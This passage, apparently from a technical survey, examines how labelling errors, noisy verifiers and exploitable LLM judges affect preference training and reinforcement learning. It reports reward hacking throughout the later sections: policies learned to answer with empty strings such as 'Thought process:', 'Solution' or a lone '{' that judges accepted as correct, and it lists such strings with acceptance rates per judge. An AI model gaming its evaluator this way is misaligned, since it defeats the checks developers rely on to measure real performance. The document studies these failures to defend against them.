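DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the training loss falls the same way whether the label is right or inverted. Tunstall and colleagues found that Zephyr's accuracy on its training pairs was perfect after one pass through the data. They took this as a sign of overfitting, but surprisingly it did not hurt the benchmark scores. Perfect accuracy also means that the model had learned the inverted pairs. Testing on held-out pairs would not have helped much to reveal the fault, because pairs built from the same scores also contain it.

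The benchmark scores looked good because most labels were right. If a fraction e of the labels is inverted, and every pair pulls equally hard on the policy, the net pull towards better answers is

1 − 2e

of its full strength. For e = 0.03 this is 94%. Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards, covered in the next section, measure how much random error training can tolerate. The UltraFeedback errors were not random, though. They all favoured answers that GPT-4 had considered among the worst, and they could have taught Zephyr a narrow bad habit, such as offering other help instead of doing the task, without much effect on its average score. OpenAI's goblin investigation, described later, concerned a habit that did spread.

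Cui and colleagues had checked their data against human judgment, but the check was too small to expose the fault. Three annotators compared 400 pairs of answers, of which 100 came from UltraFeedback. At an error rate of 3%, about three of those 100 would have been faulty. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators only 59.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, so three extra disagreements would have been hard to notice.

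Cui and colleagues' reward-model results contained a better clue. They trained one version on the average of the four ratings and another on the overall score, mixing in the same human preference data each time. The two were nearly equal on three of the four tests, but on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions, the overall-score version was right on 62.0% of pairs and the average-rating version on 65.2%. WebGPT was also the only test with no related data in the training mix, so performance on it probably depended most on UltraFeedback. To explain the gap, they suggested that separate ratings are more precise and that seeing four answers together makes GPT-4 more consistent. Both explanations are reasonable, but inverted scores could also explain the gap if they were present in that training data.

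Argilla also noticed that high overall scores seemed to go with answers from less powerful models. A program could have caught this with a simple count of how often each of the 17 models won, since a weak model often beating GPT-4 is a reason to check the scores.

Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they chose the answer with the "highest mean score", which sounds like the average of the four ratings, but Argilla found that they had used the overall score. A reader who knew about the fault but had seen only their paper might have assumed that Zephyr was unaffected.

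### What the repair changed

Argilla averaged the four ratings for each answer instead of waiting for corrected overall scores. It took the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from those with a lower average. It then trained a model, Notus, starting from the same fine-tuned model as Zephyr and using nearly the same DPO recipe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Zephyr | Notus | Difference |
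|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | Conversation | 7.34 | 7.30 | −0.04 |
| AlpacaEval (% wins) | Following instructions | 90.60 | 91.42 | +0.82 |
| ARC (%) | School science | 62.03 | 64.59 | +2.56 |
| HellaSwag (%) | Choosing a plausible continuation | 84.36 | 84.78 | +0.42 |
| MMLU (%) | Academic subjects | 61.07 | 63.03 | +1.96 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | Resisting common misconceptions | 57.45 | 54.37 | −3.08 |
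| Winogrande (%) | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 77.74 | 79.40 | +1.66 |
| GSM8K (%) | Arithmetic word problems | 12.74 | 15.16 | +2.42 |
| DROP (%) | Reading and calculation | 9.66 | 8.91 | −0.75 |

The improvement is small, and on the two chat benchmarks there may be none. Notus's lead on AlpacaEval amounts to about seven of the 805 questions and is smaller than the standard error of Zephyr's score (1.03 points). Training length seems to have mattered more. Tunstall and colleagues report that a version of Zephyr trained for one epoch of DPO scored 86.07% on AlpacaEval, while the final model, trained for three, scored 90.60%.

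Notus averages 0.7 points higher on the seven academic tests. TruthfulQA, where it lost the most, is unreliable for both models because Cui and colleagues' prompts included all of its questions. Without TruthfulQA, the lead grows to 1.4 points. That may be a real gain, but the comparison uses only one training run of each model.

It is even harder to say how much of the gain came from removing the inverted scores. The new method picked a different chosen answer for about 30,000 of the 63,000 prompts, and the fault can explain only about 2,000 of those changes. Most of the others must have come from using the average of ratings that GPT-4 gave to the answers side by side, instead of a score that it gave to each answer in isolation. Argilla also adjusted a few training settings. Notus therefore tested a different labelling method that also happened to remove the fault.

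A cleaner experiment would correct only the faulty scores, retrain, and compare the result with both Zephyr and Notus. In a revision of Notus's model card, dvilasuero called it an open question whether critique scores or ratings would work better once Argilla had fixed the data, and added that the Hugging Face team had run another experiment to validate the new labels, but did not give the result.

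### A sign error nobody could miss

An earlier fault at OpenAI inverted the whole reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone, using a reward model that had learned from people's choices. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. According to the paper, this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As a result, training favoured the lowest-rated text, and the model still wrote fluently. In the earlier formula, each answer's probability was pushed towards its old value times e^(−r/β) instead of e^(r/β).

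The instructions had told human labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

With the 2019 bug, e = 1 and 1 − 2e = −1, so training pushed the model at full strength in the wrong direction. Anyone who read a single output would have known something was broken, but the researchers were asleep and the run continued to the end. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller stop the training, much as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to halt the assembly line. That would probably have worked for the 2019 bug, but it would have done little about UltraFeedback, where the finished model gave good answers and the evidence of the fault was in the data.

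### Four ratings and one verdict

Averaging the ratings avoided the inverted scores, but it also involved a value judgment, because an equal average treats one point of truthfulness as worth one point of helpfulness. Suppose answer A gets 5 for instruction-following, 3 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while answer B gets 4, 5, 4 and 3. A wins with an average of 4.25 against 4.0, but if truthfulness counts double, B wins by 4.2 to 4.0. The data doesn't show which weighting is right, and after the conversion to "chosen" and "rejected" the policy learns only that one answer beat the other.

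*MAPES* (2026), a method that keeps the values separate during training, shows that overall preferences can be only loosely related to the ratings. It started with 43,080 UltraFeedback pairs that had complete ratings and an overall preference for the chosen answer, and assigned each pair to the value on which the chosen answer had the largest lead. In 5,417 pairs, about one in eight, the chosen answer did not lead on any of the four values. Even if these pairs included all of the roughly 2,000 inverted scores, most would need another explanation. Of the remaining pairs, 14,169 were assigned to helpfulness and 5,749 to truthfulness, but the procedure broke ties in favour of helpfulness, which exaggerates the difference.

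*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, re-scored 500 random pairs with existing reward models to test whether the chosen-or-rejected labels capture quality in general or one particular trade-off. A general-purpose model that had not trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the labels on 73.0% of pairs, and a second general-purpose model agreed on 74.6%. The part of the second model that scores safety agreed on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly below the 50% expected by chance. The study presents this as evidence that the labels favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety.

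The evidence for a real conflict is fairly weak. The 45.2% figure is close to the 50% expected by chance, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety-related conversations, so the safety score may have had little to measure in many of the 500 pairs. Still, the result makes it plausible that these labels give little help to a developer who wants a safe assistant. Reweighting the four ratings would not necessarily change that, because GPT-4 never rated the answers for safety.

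## Training with deliberately corrupted rewards: how much judge error is tolerable

The inverted UltraFeedback scores had little visible effect on Zephyr, but they reached only about 3% of its training pairs. To study higher error rates, researchers start with a reliable reward and corrupt it on purpose, so they know exactly which errors they added. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation that predicts whether errors will only slow training down or make the policy worse.

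### An equation for noisy rewards

Suppose every answer to a single prompt is either good or bad, and a share p of the policy's answers are bad. The judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Good answers earn 1 at the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and bad answers at its false positive rate (FPR), so their average rewards differ by Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves this gap unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation σ. A good answer's average advantage is therefore J/σ higher than a bad one's. If the reward is always 0 or 1, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the average reward, TPR − Jp.

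The remaining step is to turn this gap into a change in p. GRPO learns by comparing answers, and comparisons between good and bad ones are most common when the policy produces both, which contributes a factor of p(1 − p). The same factor enters again because a push of a given size on the policy's weights moves p most when p is near 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 100%. With η for the learning rate, the result is

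dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p, the share of bad answers, rises or falls. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0. If J is zero, p only drifts randomly, because each group is a small random sample. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1, so more training makes the policy worse.

When J is positive, Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise as "rate, not fate", meaning that it changes how long training takes, but the policy should end up in the same place as with a perfect judge. They estimate that training with a judge at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. The policy must produce at least some good answers at the start, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples.

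### Two judges on the same prompt

The table applies the equation to a prompt where half of the policy's answers are bad.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | σ | Rate of change of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.125η |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | −0.077η |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.48 | +0.013η |

Judge A trains the policy at about 61% of the perfect judge's speed. Solving the equation over time shows that judge A takes 1.7 times as long to reduce the bad answers from 50% to 10%, close to the rule of thumb's 1/J, but three times as long to reduce them to 1%. With a perfect judge, σ shrinks as bad answers become rare, so the few that remain get large negative advantages. Judge A still rejects a tenth of the good answers, which keeps σ from shrinking. Even in this idealised model, the last improvements can therefore take far longer than the rule of thumb's estimate.

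Judge B slowly makes the policy worse. But on a prompt where 80% of the answers are good, it judges 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 54% of them correctly, so a developer who saw only that figure might think it was weak but usable.

### Testing the boundary on code

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, supplied the true verdicts. The researchers flipped these verdicts at random at fixed rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

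| J | TPR | FPR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |

The direction changed where the equation predicts, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The training software may have contributed to that collapse by giving zero reward to answers over the length limit.

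The experiment gives much weaker support to the claim that noise leaves the final outcome unchanged. When training stopped, every noisy run was still behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up. Their theory also predicts that when training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so a noisier judge leaves it permanently worse.

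The two settings with J = 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, with false positives doing more damage than false negatives (good answers that the judge rejects). The paper links this to the speed of learning late in training, but that part of the theory favours the lenient judge, which never rejects a good answer and did worse. The start of training explains the gap better. With 87% of answers bad, σ is about 0.19 for the strict judge and 0.44 for the lenient one, so the equation gives the strict judge more than twice the effect per step.

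### Flipping whole groups at once

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the pattern of the errors as well as their rate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset and evaluated it on 90 others. Each problem has three unit tests, and an answer's score is the share it passes. In the main experiment, they decided at random, for each group of 16 answers, whether to flip every test result in the group. Each score below is the average of two evaluations late in training.

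| Groups flipped | Validation score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. A flip rate of 20% lowered the score by well under one point, although the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points.

Flipping a whole group is a fairly mild error because it reverses every advantage without otherwise scrambling the ranking of the answers. If a fraction e of groups is flipped, the average push is 1 − 2e of its full strength, the same factor as for inverted preference pairs. Flipping individual answers' results scrambles the order within a group, as the judge's one mistake did in the iron-tablet example. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 with whole groups flipped, 0.864 with individual answers flipped, and 0.854 with individual test results flipped. The last two figures come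 from only two runs each.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in a grid of 25 combinations. For each group, they turned all passes into failures with probability equal to the false-negative rate (FNR, or 1 − TPR) and, in a separate random draw, turned all failures into passes with probability equal to the FPR. They report the best validation score for each combination.

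| FPR | FNR 0.05 | FNR 0.15 | FNR 0.30 | FNR 0.40 | FNR 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| 0.15 | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.901 | 0.860 |
| 0.30 | 0.905 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.895 | 0.888 |
| 0.40 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.843 |
| 0.50 | 0.878 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.823 | 0.781 |

Every setting used the same single random seed, so small differences between settings mean little. The grid also can't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. If only one of the two errors is drawn, all the answers in the group get the same test score and GRPO has nothing to compare. If both are drawn, the order of the answers' scores reverses. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change how likely each of these outcomes is.

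### A high peak where J is zero

The bottom-right cell seems contradictory because the score peaked at 0.781, far above the untrained model's 0.487, even though J is zero when both rates are 0.5. A quarter of the groups keep their true rewards, a quarter get reversed rewards and half get no usable comparison, so the test results provide no useful signal on average.

One reason is that the researchers left part of the reward uncorrupted. An answer without a block of Python code always received −0.25, whether or not its test results were corrupted. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it finished an answer. Learning to finish and present some code would raise its score even if its programming did not improve. The records do not show how much of the gain came from this.

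The grid also reports the best of some 26 evaluations, which overstates the performance of a run whose scores swing widely. When the researchers flipped half of all groups in the main experiment, the average peak was 0.599 but the late average was only 0.355. GRPO's limit on the size of updates also prevents true and reversed rewards from cancelling exactly. The 0.781 is an average of two runs' peaks. For these reasons, it is poor evidence that a judge with J = 0 can teach a model to program.

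Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with AI judges, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the rewards from that judge kept rising. Randomly flipping 40% of groups had done less harm than the small judge, with an average peak of 0.817. There was only one run per judge, but the small judge's result suggests that its errors did not act like random flips.

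### Tests that accept the same wrong programs every time

Random flips also differ from real grading errors in that experimenters draw them afresh each time, whereas a weak test accepts the same wrong program whenever the policy writes it. Zhang (2026) studied such repeated errors in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The grader was a test suite, not an AI judge, so the results apply to AI feedback only by analogy. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the criterion for harm before training.

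Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on 250 MBPP problems. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. After 400 steps, Zhang scored both groups of models on 292 other problems, using the larger kind of test set. The models trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below Zhang's preset limit of 1.5.

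During training, however, the original tests gave rewards 8.37 points higher than the extra tests did. Zhang examined all 2,821 answers that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and found real bugs in 47.6% of them. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The 47.6% estimate had started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang identified more faults in the extra tests, and its confidence interval runs from 36% to 61%. In two other small models, the share of these answers with real bugs was 45% and 63%.

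The errors were concentrated on particular problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and flagged the problems where some answers passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the flagged problems, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the false positives.

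The false positives did not become more common during training, even in 800-step runs of the other two models, although one of those comparisons was too small to rule out moderate growth. The untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. A wrong program that passed earned the same reward as a correct one, so the reward did not favour wrong programs over correct ones. The models were small and the problems were short, and longer tasks may give models more to exploit.

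### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

All the calculations with J assume that a judge is equally likely to accept any bad answer. Real judges are more likely to accept some kinds of bad answer, such as long or confident ones, and a policy can learn to write more of those. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, among answers that deserve the same reward, its probability does not depend on the prompt or the answer, and systematic if it does. Systematic error rates, unlike random ones, can change during training as the policy changes.

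*Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers trained two models on decimal sums, using a checker with planted faults. One version of the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer that contained "python". After training with the "Certainly" fault, models solved 64.3% of the sums. After training with the "python" fault, they solved 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct.

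J does not predict this collapse. The faulty checker accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 1 and J could never fall below zero. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20% of a policy's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but contain "python", and 70% are wrong without it. The checker accepts an eighth of the wrong answers, so J is 0.875, which looks excellent. But the correct answers and the wrong "python" answers all earn a reward of 1 and get the same advantage, +1.53, so training pushes the policy towards both. Writing something that looks like code works on every sum, while correct arithmetic must be worked out each time, so the code habit is probably easier to learn. Egashira and colleagues found that the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number.

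"Certainly" did less damage because a policy can begin an answer with that word and still do the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer contained it, nearly all of them earned the full reward, and learning stalled. Across many three-token phrases, the outcome depended mainly on how common the phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were right more often than other answers.

A checker with a lower error rate can produce worse policies. One faulty checker accepted wrong sums slightly above or below the true value. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the policies did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

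False negatives were usually less harmful, since a policy gets more reward by avoiding them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

Zhang's false positives were also systematic, but they did not spread. They seem to have been tied to individual problems, with no shared feature that the policy could add to every answer. On the problem with the most persistent errors, the 55 buggy programs that Zhang confirmed were all different. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, also distinguish between systematic errors that a policy can learn to trigger and those that it can't. However, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and results from Qwen may not carry over to other models, even for random errors. In one study they reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B learned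 well with 40% of its rewards flipped, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

Occasionally using a correct checker helps, but how much depends on the fault. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step was enough to keep policies from stalling. Preventing the "python" collapse required one at every other step, and in most cases the policy still produced the trigger.

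A positive J is necessary but not sufficient for an AI judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of mathematics problems. Its J is about 0.50, so if its errors were random, training should take roughly twice as long as with an error-free judge. But some AI judges accept answers with no content, and a policy can produce such answers for any prompt.

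## A judge that accepted the word "Solution": how a policy finds judge errors

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a policy earned rewards for answers with no content. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. For each of about 30,000 questions, the judge saw the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer. It replied YES if it judged that the two answers matched and NO otherwise. The policy received a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

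During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. The run penalized this movement, but with a strength of only 0.01. At that strength, the formula from the first section multiplies the weight of a rewarded answer by e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty did little to limit the movement.

The researchers then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the answers as correct. It also accepted the single word "Solution" on 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the data set.

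### Empty answers across judges and data sets

To measure how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten fixed strings as answers to every question in five test sets. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and "Solution" in four languages. None of these answers a question, so every YES is a false positive. The table shows the results alongside each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a test made up of ordinary answers.

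| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Average FPR on the ten strings | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

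Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but one accepts empty answers more than four times as often as the other. Youden's index calculated from ordinary answers would not show this difference either, because nearly all of those answers are real attempts.

A test with one string or one subject could also miss the flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on a set of general questions but accepted it on 57.7% of competition mathematics problems. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the problems from one mathematics contest and "Solution" on 0.1%.

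Blocking known phrases would not help much either. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to the ones they had tried. One they found was "Let's do this step by step." GPT-4o accepted it half the time on arithmetic word problems.

Newer judges can do much better. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 worthless strings on two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 mathematics problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other 12. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was nearly as strict with most strings, but it accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems.

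### Why a larger judge can be easier to fool

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate varied unevenly with model size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts agreed with human ones barely more often than by chance. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the question and then compares the reference answer with its own solution rather than with the policy's answer. When the two match, it replies YES. This would explain why a judge that is good at mathematics accepts a colon as the answer to a mathematics problem.

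They tested this explanation by removing the question from the judge's prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on arithmetic word problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition mathematics. On the open-ended questions in NaturalReasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The explanation therefore fits mathematics better than general reasoning, where a judge also often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

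The prompt may also explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on mathematics problems and found that larger judges were mostly harder to fool. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of them. However, they left the question out of this judge's prompt and told it to reject nonsensical answers, and most of their strings were different.

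However, leaving out the question is not a reliable fix. With that same prompt, Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems. With Zhao and colleagues' question-free prompt, the same model accepted the phrase on only 12.1% of competition problems. The problem sets differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The false-positive rate therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, and a developer who rewords the prompt has to measure it again.

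### Voting and retraining as defences

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict is a common way to make it more reliable. Zhao and colleagues did this with five verdicts per answer, prompting the judges to reason step by step. The results depended on both the judge and the subject.

| Judge | Questions | FPR, one direct verdict | FPR, majority of five reasoned verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
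| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 51.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Arithmetic | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 9.0% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Competition mathematics | 85.6% | 42.5% |

The experiment added reasoning and voting together, so it does not show which caused each change. (A later section covers judges that reason before scoring.) But voting alone cannot repair this kind of error, because it strengthens whichever verdict the judge already tends to give. If a judge accepts an empty answer 20% of the time, a majority of five independent votes accepts it only 6% of the time, but if the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the majority accepts it 99% of the time.

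Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 judged answers and drew 20,000 of its questions at random. They had GPT-4o-mini answer these step by step, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled it NO. A typical example was a statement that the mode, median and average must be found. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples. The retrained judge accepted the ten test strings only 0.1% of the time, even though none of them appeared among the truncated answers.

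Most of that improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary examples. An earlier team had fine-tuned the same model on those alone, which reduced the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers mainly helped with the worst remaining cases, where the highest rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The labels on the ordinary examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had accepted "Thought Process:", but its verdicts on real attempts were probably accurate enough to teach a smaller model to compare answers.

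Retraining also raised the judge's agreement with human verdicts from 0.80 to 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the judge had not simply learned to output NO. But Zhao and colleagues report no training run that used the retrained judge, and Gupta and Joshi list this as a gap in the evidence.

In another study they review, researchers did use a retrained judge for reinforcement learning. They searched for strings that the judge accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten runs, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two data sets. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

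### The more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues wanted to replace the rules that most developers use to check mathematical answers. Answers that a rule accepts are almost always right, but the rules they tested rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format. One rule did not recognise 45° as equal to π/4. The researchers therefore had a small judge recheck every answer that the rules rejected.

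Their first judge was a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. To improve it, they fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each setup and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Feedback in training | Judge's TPR | Correct share of accepted answers | Worthless answers accepted | Policy's best average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
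| Rules alone | – | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules and original judge | 49% | 68% | 12.3% | 57.3 |
| Rules and fine-tuned judge | 62% | 73% | 18.8% | 55.6 |

The first two judge columns cover only answers that the rules had rejected, so the figures are low. Fine-tuning improved the judge on both measures but made it easier to fool, and the policy trained with it did barely better than the one trained with the rules.

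The score of 55.6 also comes from the best point in the run, before the policy collapsed. After about 450 training steps, the judge's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o, the reference check, rated the same policy's answers much lower. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of random characters. In a similar run on science questions, the policy's score on a hard science test fell from 36.4% to 35.9% after training with the fine-tuned judge, while training with rules alone raised it to 41.4%.

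The judge's written reasoning shows one way the trick worked. For a problem whose reference answer was 0.3, the policy answered "{". The judge took the missing number from the reference answer, described "{" as a set containing 0.3, and concluded that such a set is equivalent to the number.

Huang and colleagues found that xVerify, a family of judges trained to return a verdict without any reasoning, almost never accepted worthless answers. The two versions they tested accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of them. In a training run with the larger version, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The researchers suggest that a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence a judge that reasons before its verdict.

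That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Qwen2.5-72B judge in the collapsed run also replied with only YES or NO. Judges seem hardest to fool when they are trained to check answers and give a verdict without reasoning first. This describes both xVerify and the judge trained on 160,000 ordinary examples. General-Verifier, which has the training but reasons first, is easier to fool, and Qwen2.5-72B, which gave direct verdicts without the training, was far worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models and prompts also differed.

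The original DeepSeek judge accepted answers made up of empty symbols on 23.6% of problems, but the policy trained with it never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy was not strong enough to find it. Later work suggests that whether a policy exploits such a flaw depends on how widely the judge accepts the same answer across problems and how often the policy happens to write it.

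### One answer for every question

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied the first factor with a model small enough to analyse completely. It had about 100,000 parameters and solved 64 multiplication problems, each with a two-digit answer. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem, so its false-positive rate never changed. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

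Before training, the wrong answer accounted for about 13% of the probability that the model gave to answers the judge accepted. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model reached 97.4% accuracy. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%, and accuracy was 84.0%. With a learning rate three times as high, the wrong answer's share rose in all ten runs.

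The difference arises because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. When the checker accepts a string on one problem, training makes that string slightly more likely on the others as well, and a rejection makes it less likely on all of them. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, rejections on the other 63 therefore counteract the increase. When the researchers gave the model separate parameters for each problem, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

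This helps explain why Zhang's weak software tests did so little harm. A buggy program that passes the tests for one problem would fail the tests for the others, whereas a judge that accepts "Thought process:" tends to accept it for most questions. It also affects which errors are worth repairing. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

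### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Lyu and colleagues combine the judge's behaviour with the policy's in a measure they call exposure. It is the number of rewards per training step that a particular kind of worthless answer can expect to earn at the start:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers of that kind × judge's FPR on them.

Suppose that a policy writes 256 answers per step, that 4% of them are just "Thought process:", and that the judge accepts this phrase 67% of the time. The judge then rewards the phrase about 7 times per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.67). If the policy wrote the phrase only once in 10,000 answers, the judge would reward it about 0.017 times per step, or once every 58 steps.

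Both factors can be measured before training. The researchers chose one string for each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone symbol, a fake system message, or a claim that the answer is correct. They submitted each string to the judge on 471 problems. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy to see how often it wrote each kind.

Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote these strings in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so the researchers planted them in a short round of fine-tuning. Each kind of string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every kind appeared once at each percentage. This separated how often the policy wrote a string from how readily the judge accepted it.

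The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each and used seven judges in total. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

| Group of runs | Judges | Prompts | Runs | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4 | Hard and easy | 24 | 7 |
| New judges | 3 | Hard | 9 | 5 |
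| No planted strings | 1 of the core judges | Hard | 3 | 0 |

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate was highest for that flaw in only six of these runs, and the policy wrote that flaw most often in only two. The 12 runs started from just three policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would.

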